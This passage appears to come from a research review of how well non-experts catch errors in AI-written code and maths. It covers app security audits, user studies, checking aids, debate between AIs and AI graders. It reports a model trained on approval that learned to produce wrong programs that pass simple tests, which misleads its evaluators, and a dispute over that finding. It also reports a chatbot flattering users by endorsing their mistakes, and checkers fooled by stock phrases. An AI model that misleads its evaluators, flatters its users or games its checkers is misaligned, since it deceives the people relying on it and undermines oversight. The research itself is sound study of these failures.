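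Niss was impressed and now thinks chatbots can help people without technical skills show experts what they need. But the prototype was not secure enough for its intended use. It also sent users' documents to Gemini for analysis instead of processing them on Lynch's own computer, which Lynch hadn't realised. The analysis on the screen could have been the same either way, so it didn't show where the documents had gone.

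Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened to the public with a more serious flaw. The Chinese technology writer wiwi (2026) reports in *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* that its founder wrote none of its code. The security firm Wiz found that anyone could read and change its Supabase database, which held 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. A stranger could have posted as any agent. The founder may well have been able to program, but the case still shows that a site can attract many users before anyone checks who can open its database.

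Sometimes the fault is outside the user's app. OECD's *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026) describes a flaw in Lovable's platform that exposed chat histories, source code and customer records from thousands of projects. Lovable denied a data breach. Better access rules in an individual app would not have protected the chats and source code that Lovable stored.

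### What nobody has counted

None of these studies includes a matched group of apps written by people. Deng and colleagues cite industry figures from OWASP, a web security foundation, in which access-control flaws affect 3.7% of applications, compared with 64% in their audit. They warn against comparing the two directly because the software and the methods differ. A more thorough search will find more flaws in any software.

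It is unclear how much of the 91% is due to AI and how much is normal for small apps built in about a week, because no human-written apps of similar size, purpose and age went through the same audit. The Wisconsin researchers made a matched comparison of crashes and hangs, but an experienced programmer had directed their agents.

Nobody has counted the projects that went well, either. A private tool that has worked well for a year may not be on GitHub or in the news, and nor may a script that has been miscalculating average sales for months. A security audit wouldn't catch that kind of error anyway, and even the 18 audited apps with no confirmed flaws may not have done what their owners wanted. A proper count would have to include the people who gave up, and check months later whether the finished programs were still giving correct results.

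## Experiments and surveys on whether non-experts notice errors

Many of the flaws in the audited apps never show on the owner's screen. Other errors are visible, such as a sales analysis that answers a different question from the one the user asked. Researchers have used surveys and experiments to study whether people notice errors. In surveys, they ask people how much they trust AI-written work and how often they check it. In experiments, they give participants work that contains known errors and count how many the participants catch.

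Surveys and experiments can give very different results for the same person. Someone who checks every program but catches only half the faults will accept as many wrong programs as someone who checks every second program and catches every fault. The first person would look twice as careful in a survey, but both have a false acceptance rate of 50%.

### Business users who knew there were mistakes

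In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu asked ten marketing and sales professionals to assess eight AI analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from an imaginary TV company. None had worked in programming or data science, but all used marketing data in their jobs at least once a month. They had good reason to be suspicious, because each analysis came with a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes and that some may be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

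The AI had written and run code for each analysis, but participants saw only an explanation in plain English. Virk and Liu corrected these explanations by hand to match the code. Participants therefore didn't need to read code to find the flaws.

One task was to work out how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI tested only $1,000. Noticing this requires no knowledge of statistics, yet only five of the ten participants did. In another task, the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering the time of year. Most participants missed this, although seasonal sales are basic marketing knowledge. In a third, the AI looked for the mix of advertising and other factors that would maximise sales but never went beyond the levels in the past data, and none of the participants objected.

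Participants caught none of the flaws consistently, and all ten participants missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. They were better at spotting a wrong step than a missing one. For example, nobody named the factors the AI should have added to its sales forecast. The blank cell in the marketer's spreadsheet is a similar case, because the output includes no mention of it.

Most of the flaws the participants reported involved technical content, despite their lack of training. A chief marketing officer complained that one analysis had no data or illustration behind it and that "we're just supposed to trust the results". But some objections were mistaken. A real estate manager thought the AI should have kept more of the data for testing its forecast than for building it, when analysts normally do the opposite. The experiment can't show how often people would reject a sound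 analysis, because all eight analyses contained at least one flaw.

The AI was Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, and a current one would probably have tested the whole range of prices. The experiment is still relevant because Virk and Liu measured what people notice when a flaw is in front of them, and the single price would be just as easy to overlook if a 2026 model had chosen it. Newer models should make fewer such mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to see. If so, the experiment overestimates how well today's users notice errors.

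The small sample is a bigger problem. Five of the ten people noticed the single price, so the 95% interval for the share of similar people who would notice it runs from 24% to 76%. Even when all ten missed a flaw, as many as 28% of similar people might have caught it. The experiment is good evidence that warnings and money don't make business users reliable checkers, but it is too small to show how unreliable they are. Virk and Liu then surveyed another 18 people to test clearer explanations, which the next section covers.

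### Wrong programs that pass the obvious tests

People who can read code also miss errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience judged AI-written Python solutions to programming puzzles. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it and write their own tests, and earned up to $9 for a correct verdict. The researchers knew which programs were right because each puzzle came with a much larger set of tests, 34 on average.

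The experiment compared a small model before and after RLHF, the training that rewards answers people approve of. There were too few human ratings of programs to train on, so the researchers instead rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a puzzle. They chose this substitute because people in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average, and those tests were simple. The substitute agreed with the students' verdicts almost as closely as the students agreed with each other.

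| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Students' verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that students accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The second row is the false acceptance rate (f in the formula for accepted answers). It covers only puzzles that the model got wrong both before and after training. Training barely changed how many programs were correct, but the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of them.

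The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of a student's three to five tests, while the untrained model's typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same puzzle passed 58.3% of the full set, yet its error was easier to find. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, which made the students rely more on their tests.

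Nine of the ten students made more mistakes after the training. With so few people, the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

In a second part of the study, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long story. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% after the model went through one version of the training, and from 46.7% to 70.2% after another.

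### A dispute over how the model learned to mislead

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025) that faults in the training probably caused much of the effect. They had planned to build on the study and found the problems while rerunning its code.

The clearest problem was in the story questions, where the code cut each story off after a few hundred words. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened training stories no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model, which scored the answers, was given none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding convincing but couldn't check whether it was true. The model being trained therefore had little to learn except how to persuade. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up giving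 the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The critics then reran one of the two versions of the story training with the full stories. They also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it went from about 52% to about 50%.

They also cut the text again while keeping the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but, unlike the original model, this one didn't gain reward while losing accuracy. The missing text seems to explain why the model didn't learn to answer correctly. It doesn't fully explain why the original model learned to mislead, since the newer model or the new instructions were enough to stop that.

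The programming part had a milder version of the same fault. The code cut off roughly a third of the puzzle descriptions, and it limited each program to 384 tokens (words or pieces of words). That limit may have encouraged the dense code that the students found hard to read. But the critics didn't rerun the programming training or repeat either trial with people.

In a reply printed with one version of the critique, the original researchers say they made the reward model flawed on purpose, because real raters rarely have time to read a long article before judging an answer about it. They add that popular training software often shortens texts, and that they never instructed or directly rewarded the model to deceive people. This is a reasonable defence of hiding the story from the reward model, but a weaker one of hiding it from the model that had to answer, because a developer who noticed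 that would normally fix it. The critics also point out that the researchers mentioned neither choice in the original paper.

Both sides accept that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading people, and Chandna and colleagues say this has already happened in real products. The experiment no longer shows how strongly ordinary RLHF has this effect.

The students' verdicts are informative for users regardless of how the programs were produced. The students had coding experience, ten minutes and the means to run the code, but they still accepted about 30% of wrong programs before the disputed training. They accepted nearly half after training had shaped the programs to pass simple tests. A non-expert who can only try a few simple inputs would probably do worse.

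### What users say about checking

In their survey of 162 vibe coders, Fawzy and colleagues compared non-developers, novices and professionals, with 54 people in each group. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the median rating in each group:

| Statement, in short | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code is often fragile or has errors | 4 | 3 | 4 |
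| The code looks correct but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| I run the code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| When there is an error, I ask the AI again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Only the last two rows show statistically significant differences. Non-developers were about as wary of AI-written code as professionals were, but they had fewer ways to act on their doubts.

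Respondents also reported how often they check the code before using it. About 45% of professionals said always, and about 45% of novices said often. Non-developers reported checking less often and were the only group in which anyone said never. Fawzy and colleagues call this a possible "perception–action gap", in which people at every level know about the risks but differ in what they do about them.

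The three groups disagreed equally with the statement that they run code without checking it, yet they reported checking at different rates. They may have meant different things by "checking". A professional may read the code, while a non-developer may click through the app once. People may also overstate how careful they are.

The groups differed in habits as well as skill, so the researchers also compared people who spent similar amounts of time coding with AI and similar amounts coding without it. After this adjustment, a person's group no longer predicted how often they checked, but their hours of coding without AI did. Each step up on the survey's scale of hours went with about 15% higher odds of more frequent checking. Writing code by hand may teach people to check, or people who like to check may like writing code by hand, and a single survey can't separate the two. Among non-developers,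 46.3% never code without AI.

Smaller surveys suggest that people believe more answers than they can verify. In *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), 88.2% of those who had used ChatGPT on one problem believed its answer, while 71.4% said they could prove it. Only about 21 people answered. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), the share of people who thought that all of an AI's answers to simple problems were correct rose over three rounds of questions from 22.2% to 25.0% and then to 47.8% (11 of 23 people). The growing trust may have been justified, because the models were improving at the same time.

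### Students who distrusted the code and used it anyway

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Aware but Unprepared*, asked 61 undergraduates in a computer security class what they thought of AI-written code and then watched what they did with it. All had at least two years of programming experience, and 51 had already completed a security course. About half (31) said they distrusted the security of AI-written code, and only 11 said they trusted it.

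The students then wrote two short programs with the help of an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly trained to suggest insecure code. The first program had to encrypt data. The assistant suggested ECB, a method that scrambles identical blocks of data identically, so patterns in the original can remain visible. The second had to run system commands, and the assistant suggested a setting that can let an attacker insert their own commands. Both suggestions ran without error. The instructions didn't mention security, and students were free to change or reject the code.

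In the first task, 58 of the 61 students submitted the insecure code, including 28 of the 31 who had said they distrusted it. The three who avoided the flaw were all from the distrustful group, but two of them had asked for a secure method by name, so they had no insecure suggestion to notice. The third saw the insecure encryption and replaced it. In the second task, the same student removed the dangerous setting, and the other 60 submitted the insecure code.

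These students might have found the flaws if someone had told them to look. Virk and Liu's business users had that warning and still missed many flaws. The two experiments therefore measure different failures, since people may not think to check for errors, or may check and still miss them. An ordinary chatbot user is at risk of both.

The study covered one class, two kinds of flaw and an assistant built to give bad advice, so 95% is not the rate at which students normally submit insecure code. After Park and colleagues sent the students reports on their mistakes, 21 students answered the trust question again, and the number who distrusted AI-written code rose from 10 to 15. The researchers didn't test whether the students' next programs were any safer. Greater distrust alone may not make them much safer, since it had protected so few students the first time.

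Trust also shifts quickly with experience. UC San Diego's *How Can Computer Science Educators Teach Students to Calibrate Trust in GenAI* describes a study of 71 computer science students who used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. After an 80-minute class, half of them trusted it more and about 17% trusted it less. They then spent ten days adding a small feature to a large existing program. Afterwards, about 39% reported more trust and 37% less. Many had learned that they needed to be competent programmers to use the tool fully. A non-expert who has only used it for small programs that worked may never learn this.

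### When a chatbot agrees with a beginner's mistake

An error can be harder to notice when a chatbot agrees with what the user already believes. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports an experiment in which novices worked on a complex problem with two chatbots. When a novice suggested a mistaken cause of the problem, one chatbot endorsed the idea and the other corrected it. Unhelpful over-reliance occurred in 47.4% of interactions with the agreeable chatbot and 3% with the other. Only the chatbot that corrected mistakes significantly improved people's results.

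Yet 71% of the participants didn't notice the flattery, and they rated the two chatbots equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the advice was right.

People who notice that something is wrong may still be unable to say what. In *IntelliExplain* (2024), people who were not professional programmers tried to correct an ordinary chatbot's code. Most often they told it what the error was and how to fix it, but these diagnoses were often inaccurate. Others reworded their original request, sometimes so imprecisely that they misled the model further. *Who's the Leader?* (2025) reports similar preliminary findings that novices struggled to verify a chatbot's advice on faulty machine-learning code.

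Current agents are much better at finding the cause of a fault when someone describes the symptom, such as an August total that looks three times too high. If the user guesses at the cause instead, the agent may look in the wrong part of the program.

### Mathematics

There seems to be no maths equivalent of the experiment with the ten programming students, in which lay people would judge complete AI solutions, some right and some wrong. Researchers have mostly recorded the answers people give after consulting a chatbot. Those answers show whether a wrong answer from the chatbot influenced people, but are little evidence of how they would judge a page of algebra.

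The largest experiments used short puzzles. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 people, using questions designed to have a tempting wrong answer. Gizmodo's *Cognitive surrender is a new and useful term* gives an example of this type of question. If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? Many people think of 100 minutes, but the answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time.

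Some participants worked alone and others could consult a chatbot whenever they liked. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), participants didn't know this, and the wrong answers sounded confident.

In the first experiment, people with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* puts accuracy with the faulty chatbot at roughly 31%, which implies about 46% for people working alone and 71% with the accurate chatbot. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer.

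The effect persisted under a 30-second time limit in the second experiment and with payment and immediate feedback in the third. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong, while those who enjoyed demanding thought were less likely to.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Anyone who can divide could have checked the widget answer, so lack of skill can't be the whole explanation. But the puzzles are designed to be tricky, and more than half of the answers were wrong even without a chatbot.

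The loss of 15 points also isn't what a typical user should expect, because the researchers decided when the chatbot would be wrong. Suppose it is right on a share a of such puzzles, and people rely on it as they did in the first experiment. Their average accuracy then changes by

25a − 15(1 − a) = 40a − 15 percentage points

People gain overall from using the chatbot whenever its accuracy, a, is above 37.5%. A current chatbot would do far better than that on puzzles like these, so using it would help people even if they checked its answers very little. They would still be poor at recognising when it was wrong, and more confident than they should be. On problems too hard for the chatbot, relying on it with so little checking would hurt them.

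Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied high school students practising mathematics with GPT-4. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the experiment involved nearly 1,000 students in Turkey. One group used an ordinary chat interface, one used a tutor that gave hints, and one had only traditional materials. Most students with the ordinary chatbot simply asked for the answer, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The chatbot was right only 51% of the time, and students copied its wrong answers onto their practice sheets.

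GPT-4 is now old, and current models would make far fewer errors at this level. Copying an answer also doesn't necessarily mean a student trusted it, as some may just have wanted to finish the sheet. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot later did worse when working on their own. This is the more lasting concern, and it would also leave them less able to check a chatbot's next answer.

*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) describes learners who worked on problems in Python and in game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices. One participant adopted a chatbot's incorrect answer to a game theory problem, and another replaced their own correct answer with the chatbot's wrong one. In the Python problems, the chatbot's core logic was often sound, but its programs did not follow the instructions, for instance by using a forbidden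 library. Learners could have caught such errors without judging the logic, by comparing the program with the rules in the question.

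## Experiments with aids that help non-experts check

Most people in the experiments above had little help finding errors. Other experiments gave people an aid, such as a clearer explanation, an example to confirm, or criticism from a second AI. A good aid should lead users to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. Much of the evidence comes from programmers, from software that simulated users, or from questions about science and law, so it applies only indirectly to non-experts checking code or maths.

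### Explanations in clear steps

Virk and Liu thought their business users might have missed flaws in an AI's sales analyses because the AI's decisions were hard to spot in paragraphs of text, or because the users didn't think of anything the AI could have done differently. In the second survey in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, 18 new marketing and sales professionals each assessed eight analyses. Four explained the AI's method in short, separate steps. The other four also gave two alternatives for each decision. For example, where the AI had measured a forecast's error in one way, the text described two other measures and their drawbacks.

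The steps made one flaw much easier to see: the AI had tested only one price instead of the whole range. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed this, compared with five of ten in the first survey. Of the nine who also saw alternatives, four noticed. These groups are small, and if the alternatives made no difference, a gap this large between the two groups of nine would still occur about 13% of the time.

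No other flaw became much easier to catch with steps alone, and the alternatives had mixed effects. On four of the eight tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws by a large margin, even though the alternatives didn't point to those flaws. Reading them may have prompted people to think harder. On three other tasks, people did better with steps alone, and two participants complained that the alternatives were too technical. Alternatives are most useful to people who can tell whether they improve on what the AI did. Only some participants could, and neither professional experience nor time spent explained the difference.

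### Descriptions that follow the code

Virk and Liu corrected the AI's explanations by hand to match its code. Ordinary users have nobody to do this, and a chatbot's summary of its own program may leave out the line that is wrong. Researchers at the University of Hong Kong have developed a partial solution called verifiable literate programming. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, from July 2026, describes the process:

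1. The user describes the program they want, and a language model writes it in Python.
2. Fixed rules translate the Python into structured English, keeping its conditions, loops and calculations. If the code uses a ready-made function with an obscure name, a model writes a short phrase for what it does, but the rules still control what goes in and what comes out.
3. A model splits the user's request into small parts and links each part to the matching lines of the description.
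4. A model looks for mismatches. A part of the request with no matching line may be a missing step, and a line with no matching part may be something the user never asked for. Linked parts can also disagree.
5. The user sees the suspicious lines, each with a question. They can accept a suggested correction, keep the line or explain what they meant. A model then changes the code, and the rules update the description.
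6. Once the user is satisfied, software searches for inputs that break any general properties the user has approved, for example that a sorted list must contain the same items as the original. The next section covers checks of this kind.

In the marketer's script, step 4 should flag the line that skips blank days, because the request for average sales didn't mention blanks. The marketer would then have to answer a question about their own sales figures, which they can do without reading code.

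The researchers based the method on a study of 394 bugs in programs that Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote for 148 difficult tasks. Two experienced programmers judged that a reader could recognise about 82% of DeepSeek's bugs and 83% of Claude's from the English description alone, usually from the faulty line and a few lines around it. Most of the rest involved details of Python's ready-made functions, which a description can't explain to someone who doesn't know how those functions should behave. Since programmers made these judgements, the figures may be too high for non-programmers.

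Vague requests caused 43.6% to 46.7% of the recognisable bugs, more than any other factor. In these cases the model made a plausible choice that the user had not confirmed, such as filtering out records the user wanted to keep.

The researchers tested the whole process on 1,140 general programming tasks and a set of much harder ones based on 30 finance papers. The share of programs that passed all their tests rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and the benchmark. The links between request and description seem to matter a great deal, since GPT-5.4 scored 91.9% on a harder subset of the general tasks with them and 72.3% without them.

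In these experiments, however, a language model played the user instead of a person, and it could look at a correct solution before answering each question. With GPT-5.4, the simulated user answered an average of 9 questions per general task and 86 per finance task. More than half of the questions led to a change in the code, but a real user might stop reading them carefully long before the end of a finance task.

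Eight people tried verifiable literate programming, half of them professional programmers and half with little programming experience. They worked on eight tasks that the AI's first attempt had failed, using this method for some and three rival methods for the others. The share of correct programs they reached with it was between the simulated results for the two models. They also rated it highest for finding faults, understanding the code and feeling confident in it, though greater confidence is only a benefit if the program is right. It slowed them down on short tasks. There were only 16 attempts with each method, half of them by inexperienced users, which is too few to show how much it helps non-programmers.

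### Confirming examples and answering questions

TiCoder, one of the rival methods, asks the user whether a program should give a certain output for a certain input, instead of describing the code. Suppose a chatbot writes five scripts for the marketer's average, three of which skip blanks and two of which count them as zero. The example "10, 20, 30 gives 20" doesn't help, because all five scripts pass it. The example "100, 200, blank, 300 gives 150" splits them three to two. If the marketer says yes, TiCoder discards the three scripts that give 200. It looks for examples that split the candidates as evenly as possible, so that either answer eliminates many of them.

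Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested this with 15 people who used Python in industry or academic research. Each person did three tasks. Each task had one correct program and four faulty ones that GPT-3.5 had written. Participants had to pick the correct one, or say that none was correct, and they could run the code. For one task they had no further help. For another they first said whether two examples were right, and for the third they saw only the inputs and had to supply the outputs themselves:

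| Help before choosing a program | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Say whether the example is right | 84% |
| Supply the output | 64% |

Asking participants to confirm examples clearly helped, and they also found the work less demanding. When they had to supply the outputs themselves, the improvement was not statistically significant. One task shows why supplying outputs is harder. The program had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, everyone who saw the proposed answer, 0, agreed with it, but half of those who had to work out the answer themselves wrote 3, the first gap inside the list.

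Fakhoury and colleagues warn that users might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. Participants rejected the wrong examples they saw in another task, but those were more obvious. A mistaken reply eliminates every correct program, so the researchers recommend letting users skip an example when they are unsure.

These participants were programmers, but people who can't program can also confirm an example if they know what the output should be. The marketer can easily tell whether four days of sales should average 150. They would find it much harder to confirm a statistical forecast, because nobody can work out the right number by eye. Examples also cover only the inputs that somebody chose.

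Another rival, ClarifyGPT, asks questions about an ambiguous request before writing any code. It could ask the marketer what a blank means, but it can't catch mistakes the model makes while writing the program. Verifiable literate programming beat both methods in the tests with simulated users, but its own developers made that comparison, and their simulated user never misread a question because of tiredness or haste. TiCoder has better evidence from real people, although its participants were not novices.

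### Evidence without a verdict

In all three methods, the user answers questions about the program's behaviour. A chatbot can also check an answer itself and show the user its verdict, its reasons or the evidence it found. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested which of these helps people most, using fact-checking instead of code or mathematics. Participants decided whether sentences written by the chatbot Gemini were accurate, and could search the web.

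Their AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. It was much less reliable on the 280 sentences about which it was least confident, where its verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time. The main comparison covers these sentences. Ten separate groups, with about 72 people in each, saw different parts of the fact-checker's work or none of it. The table shows how six of the groups did compared with people who had no help:

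| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence score | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
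| Two opposing cases | No clear change | No clear change |

People who saw the AI's quotations, reasoning and verdict judged 86% of sentences correctly when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. But they did worse than people without help when the AI was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. People who saw only search results and quotations judged 79.3% correctly when the AI was right, and did no worse than people without help when it was wrong. Only this kind of help significantly raised overall accuracy on these sentences.

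In a later round, the same pool of participants had become better at fact-checking and judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly without help. Quotations no longer made a difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Aids may therefore be most useful to beginners, though this experiment can't show how long people new to judging programs would keep benefiting.

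A comparable aid for the marketer would list the days the script counted, the total and the number it divided by, without saying that the result is correct. The marketer could then see that the script divided by 3. Nobody in this experiment judged a calculation, so we don't know whether such a list would work as well as quotations did.

### Debate between two AIs

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so even a judge who couldn't have found the right answer can recognise it. Two experiments with human judges produced different results.

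Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a chatbot that they knew was usually, but not always, right. The chatbot had answered 75% of the questions correctly when asked directly. After questioning it, people were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting its answers.

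Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. They scored 73% and the others 69%, which was not a significant benefit overall, but the arguments did help when the chatbot was wrong. In a second study, two groups checked long answers from GPT-4 by researching online, and one group also had GPT-4's advice on how to check them. The advice gave no overall advantage, and the online research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when the answers were wrong.

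In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues found that a debate between two AIs helped people choose the true statement. Their experiments involved 507 people and little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants began with a mistaken belief about their topic. After two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three short turns each, the share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, there was no real change in the share, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

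The different set-ups could explain the different results. The single adviser in the 2026 study argued for the false statement as often as for the true one, so people who believed it would be right half the time. The chatbot in the 2025 study was right three times out of four. Anything that makes people doubt such a chatbot can help them reject the one wrong answer in four, but it can also lead them to reject the three correct ones. Most people who use a current chatbot for everyday code or mathematics are in a situation closer to that of the 2025 study.

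Even after the debate, accuracy was 57.6%, not much better than guessing between two statements. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for the more confident, raised accuracy to 65.3%. In this experiment, more confident judges were right more often. Among judges who had read a debate, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

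None of these people judged code or mathematics. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, did use code, but their judges were all AI models. In each trial, a strong model answered a question, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The questions were 976 problems from programming contests and 120 logic puzzles with coloured grids. The researchers tested five pairs of models and compared debate with a format in which only the first model argued for its answer. Their score gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones:

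| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Change with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | No clear change |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | No clear change |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the three pairs that improved, the critic helped mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. The false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected right answers about as often as before.

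Unlike the others, these pairs had a critic that was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a judge that checked what the critic said. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had done some checking of its own in 67% to 82% of the cases that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, that share fell to between 16% and 31%, because the judge summarised the arguments instead of testing them, a mistake that people can easily make too.

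Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. A user could therefore ask a second chatbot for one criticism and skip the debate. For a program, the most useful criticism includes an input on which the program fails. A non-expert can run the program on that input, but they still need to know what the correct result is.

### A second chatbot as the only checker

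Many users will also want the second chatbot to judge whether the answer is correct. In 2025 this would often have been a bad idea. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave six models wrong solutions to mathematics problems and asked for the first faulty step. GPT-4o found it in 54% of the solutions to school problems and 39% of those to harder ones. Giving it a correct solution for comparison raised these figures only to 64% and 44%. A model's ability to solve a problem did not reliably predict whether it could find the mistake. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, which was specially trained to solve mathematics problems, did worst of the six in half of the tests.

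Models have improved a lot since then, but checking remains imperfect. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested six models on competition proofs that people had graded. Smaller models were at most about 10% less accurate than the leading ones, but up to about 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof again. The wording of the request affected every model's accuracy. With better instructions, the fairly small Qwen3.5-35B matched Gemini 3.1 Pro.

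In October 2026, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* reported a test in which 20 leading models graded solutions to problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad. The solutions contained deliberate errors, and experts had already graded them. The models' grades matched the experts' grades less closely than other experts' grades would. A user who asks a chatbot to check a proof should therefore ask more than once, in a new conversation each time. If the verdicts differ, at least one is wrong, though several identical verdicts can also be wrong.

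Checkers also differ in which kind of mistake they tend to make. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checkers, cites one language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Another checker, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The formula for accepted answers shows how much an acceptance from each would be worth:

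| Share of answers right before checking | Right if the lenient checker accepts | Right if the strict checker accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 60% | 79% | 98% |

The strict checker is much better for someone who can ask for another answer whenever it rejects one. The comparison is only approximate, because the strict checker was given wrong answers that researchers had made by altering correct ones, and these may be easier to spot than a chatbot's own mistakes.

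Some checkers are also easy to fool. Adding a single symbol or a stock opening phrase made Llama-3-70B accept wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1. These are old models, and users are unlikely to add these tricks themselves. But developers who train a chatbot to satisfy an automatic checker may teach it to exploit such weaknesses.

### How often models make the same mistakes

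Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how often AI-written programs fail the same tests. Twelve models, most now old, wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. The researchers kept the programs that passed three basic tests, then compared which further tests each one failed.

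Suppose two programs each fail 4 out of 10 tests. If their failures were unrelated, they would share 4 × 4 / 10 = 1.6 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If they fail the same four tests, they share 2.4 more than expected, or three standard deviations. Across all pairs, the average excess was about two standard deviations on ordinary tests and 3.4 on edge cases, such as the largest input that a problem allows. On ordinary tests, 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance.

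Voting therefore helped only a little. A majority vote of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, voting produced only 24% of the possible gain. Asking for the program in a different way, or in another programming language, made little difference. Using different models helped more, but their programs still often failed on the same tests, as Ron and colleagues found with the missile-launch program.

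Better models don't necessarily solve this. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were individually accurate or came from the same developer. In an extreme example from outside code and mathematics, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a user would have had no way of knowing which one to believe.

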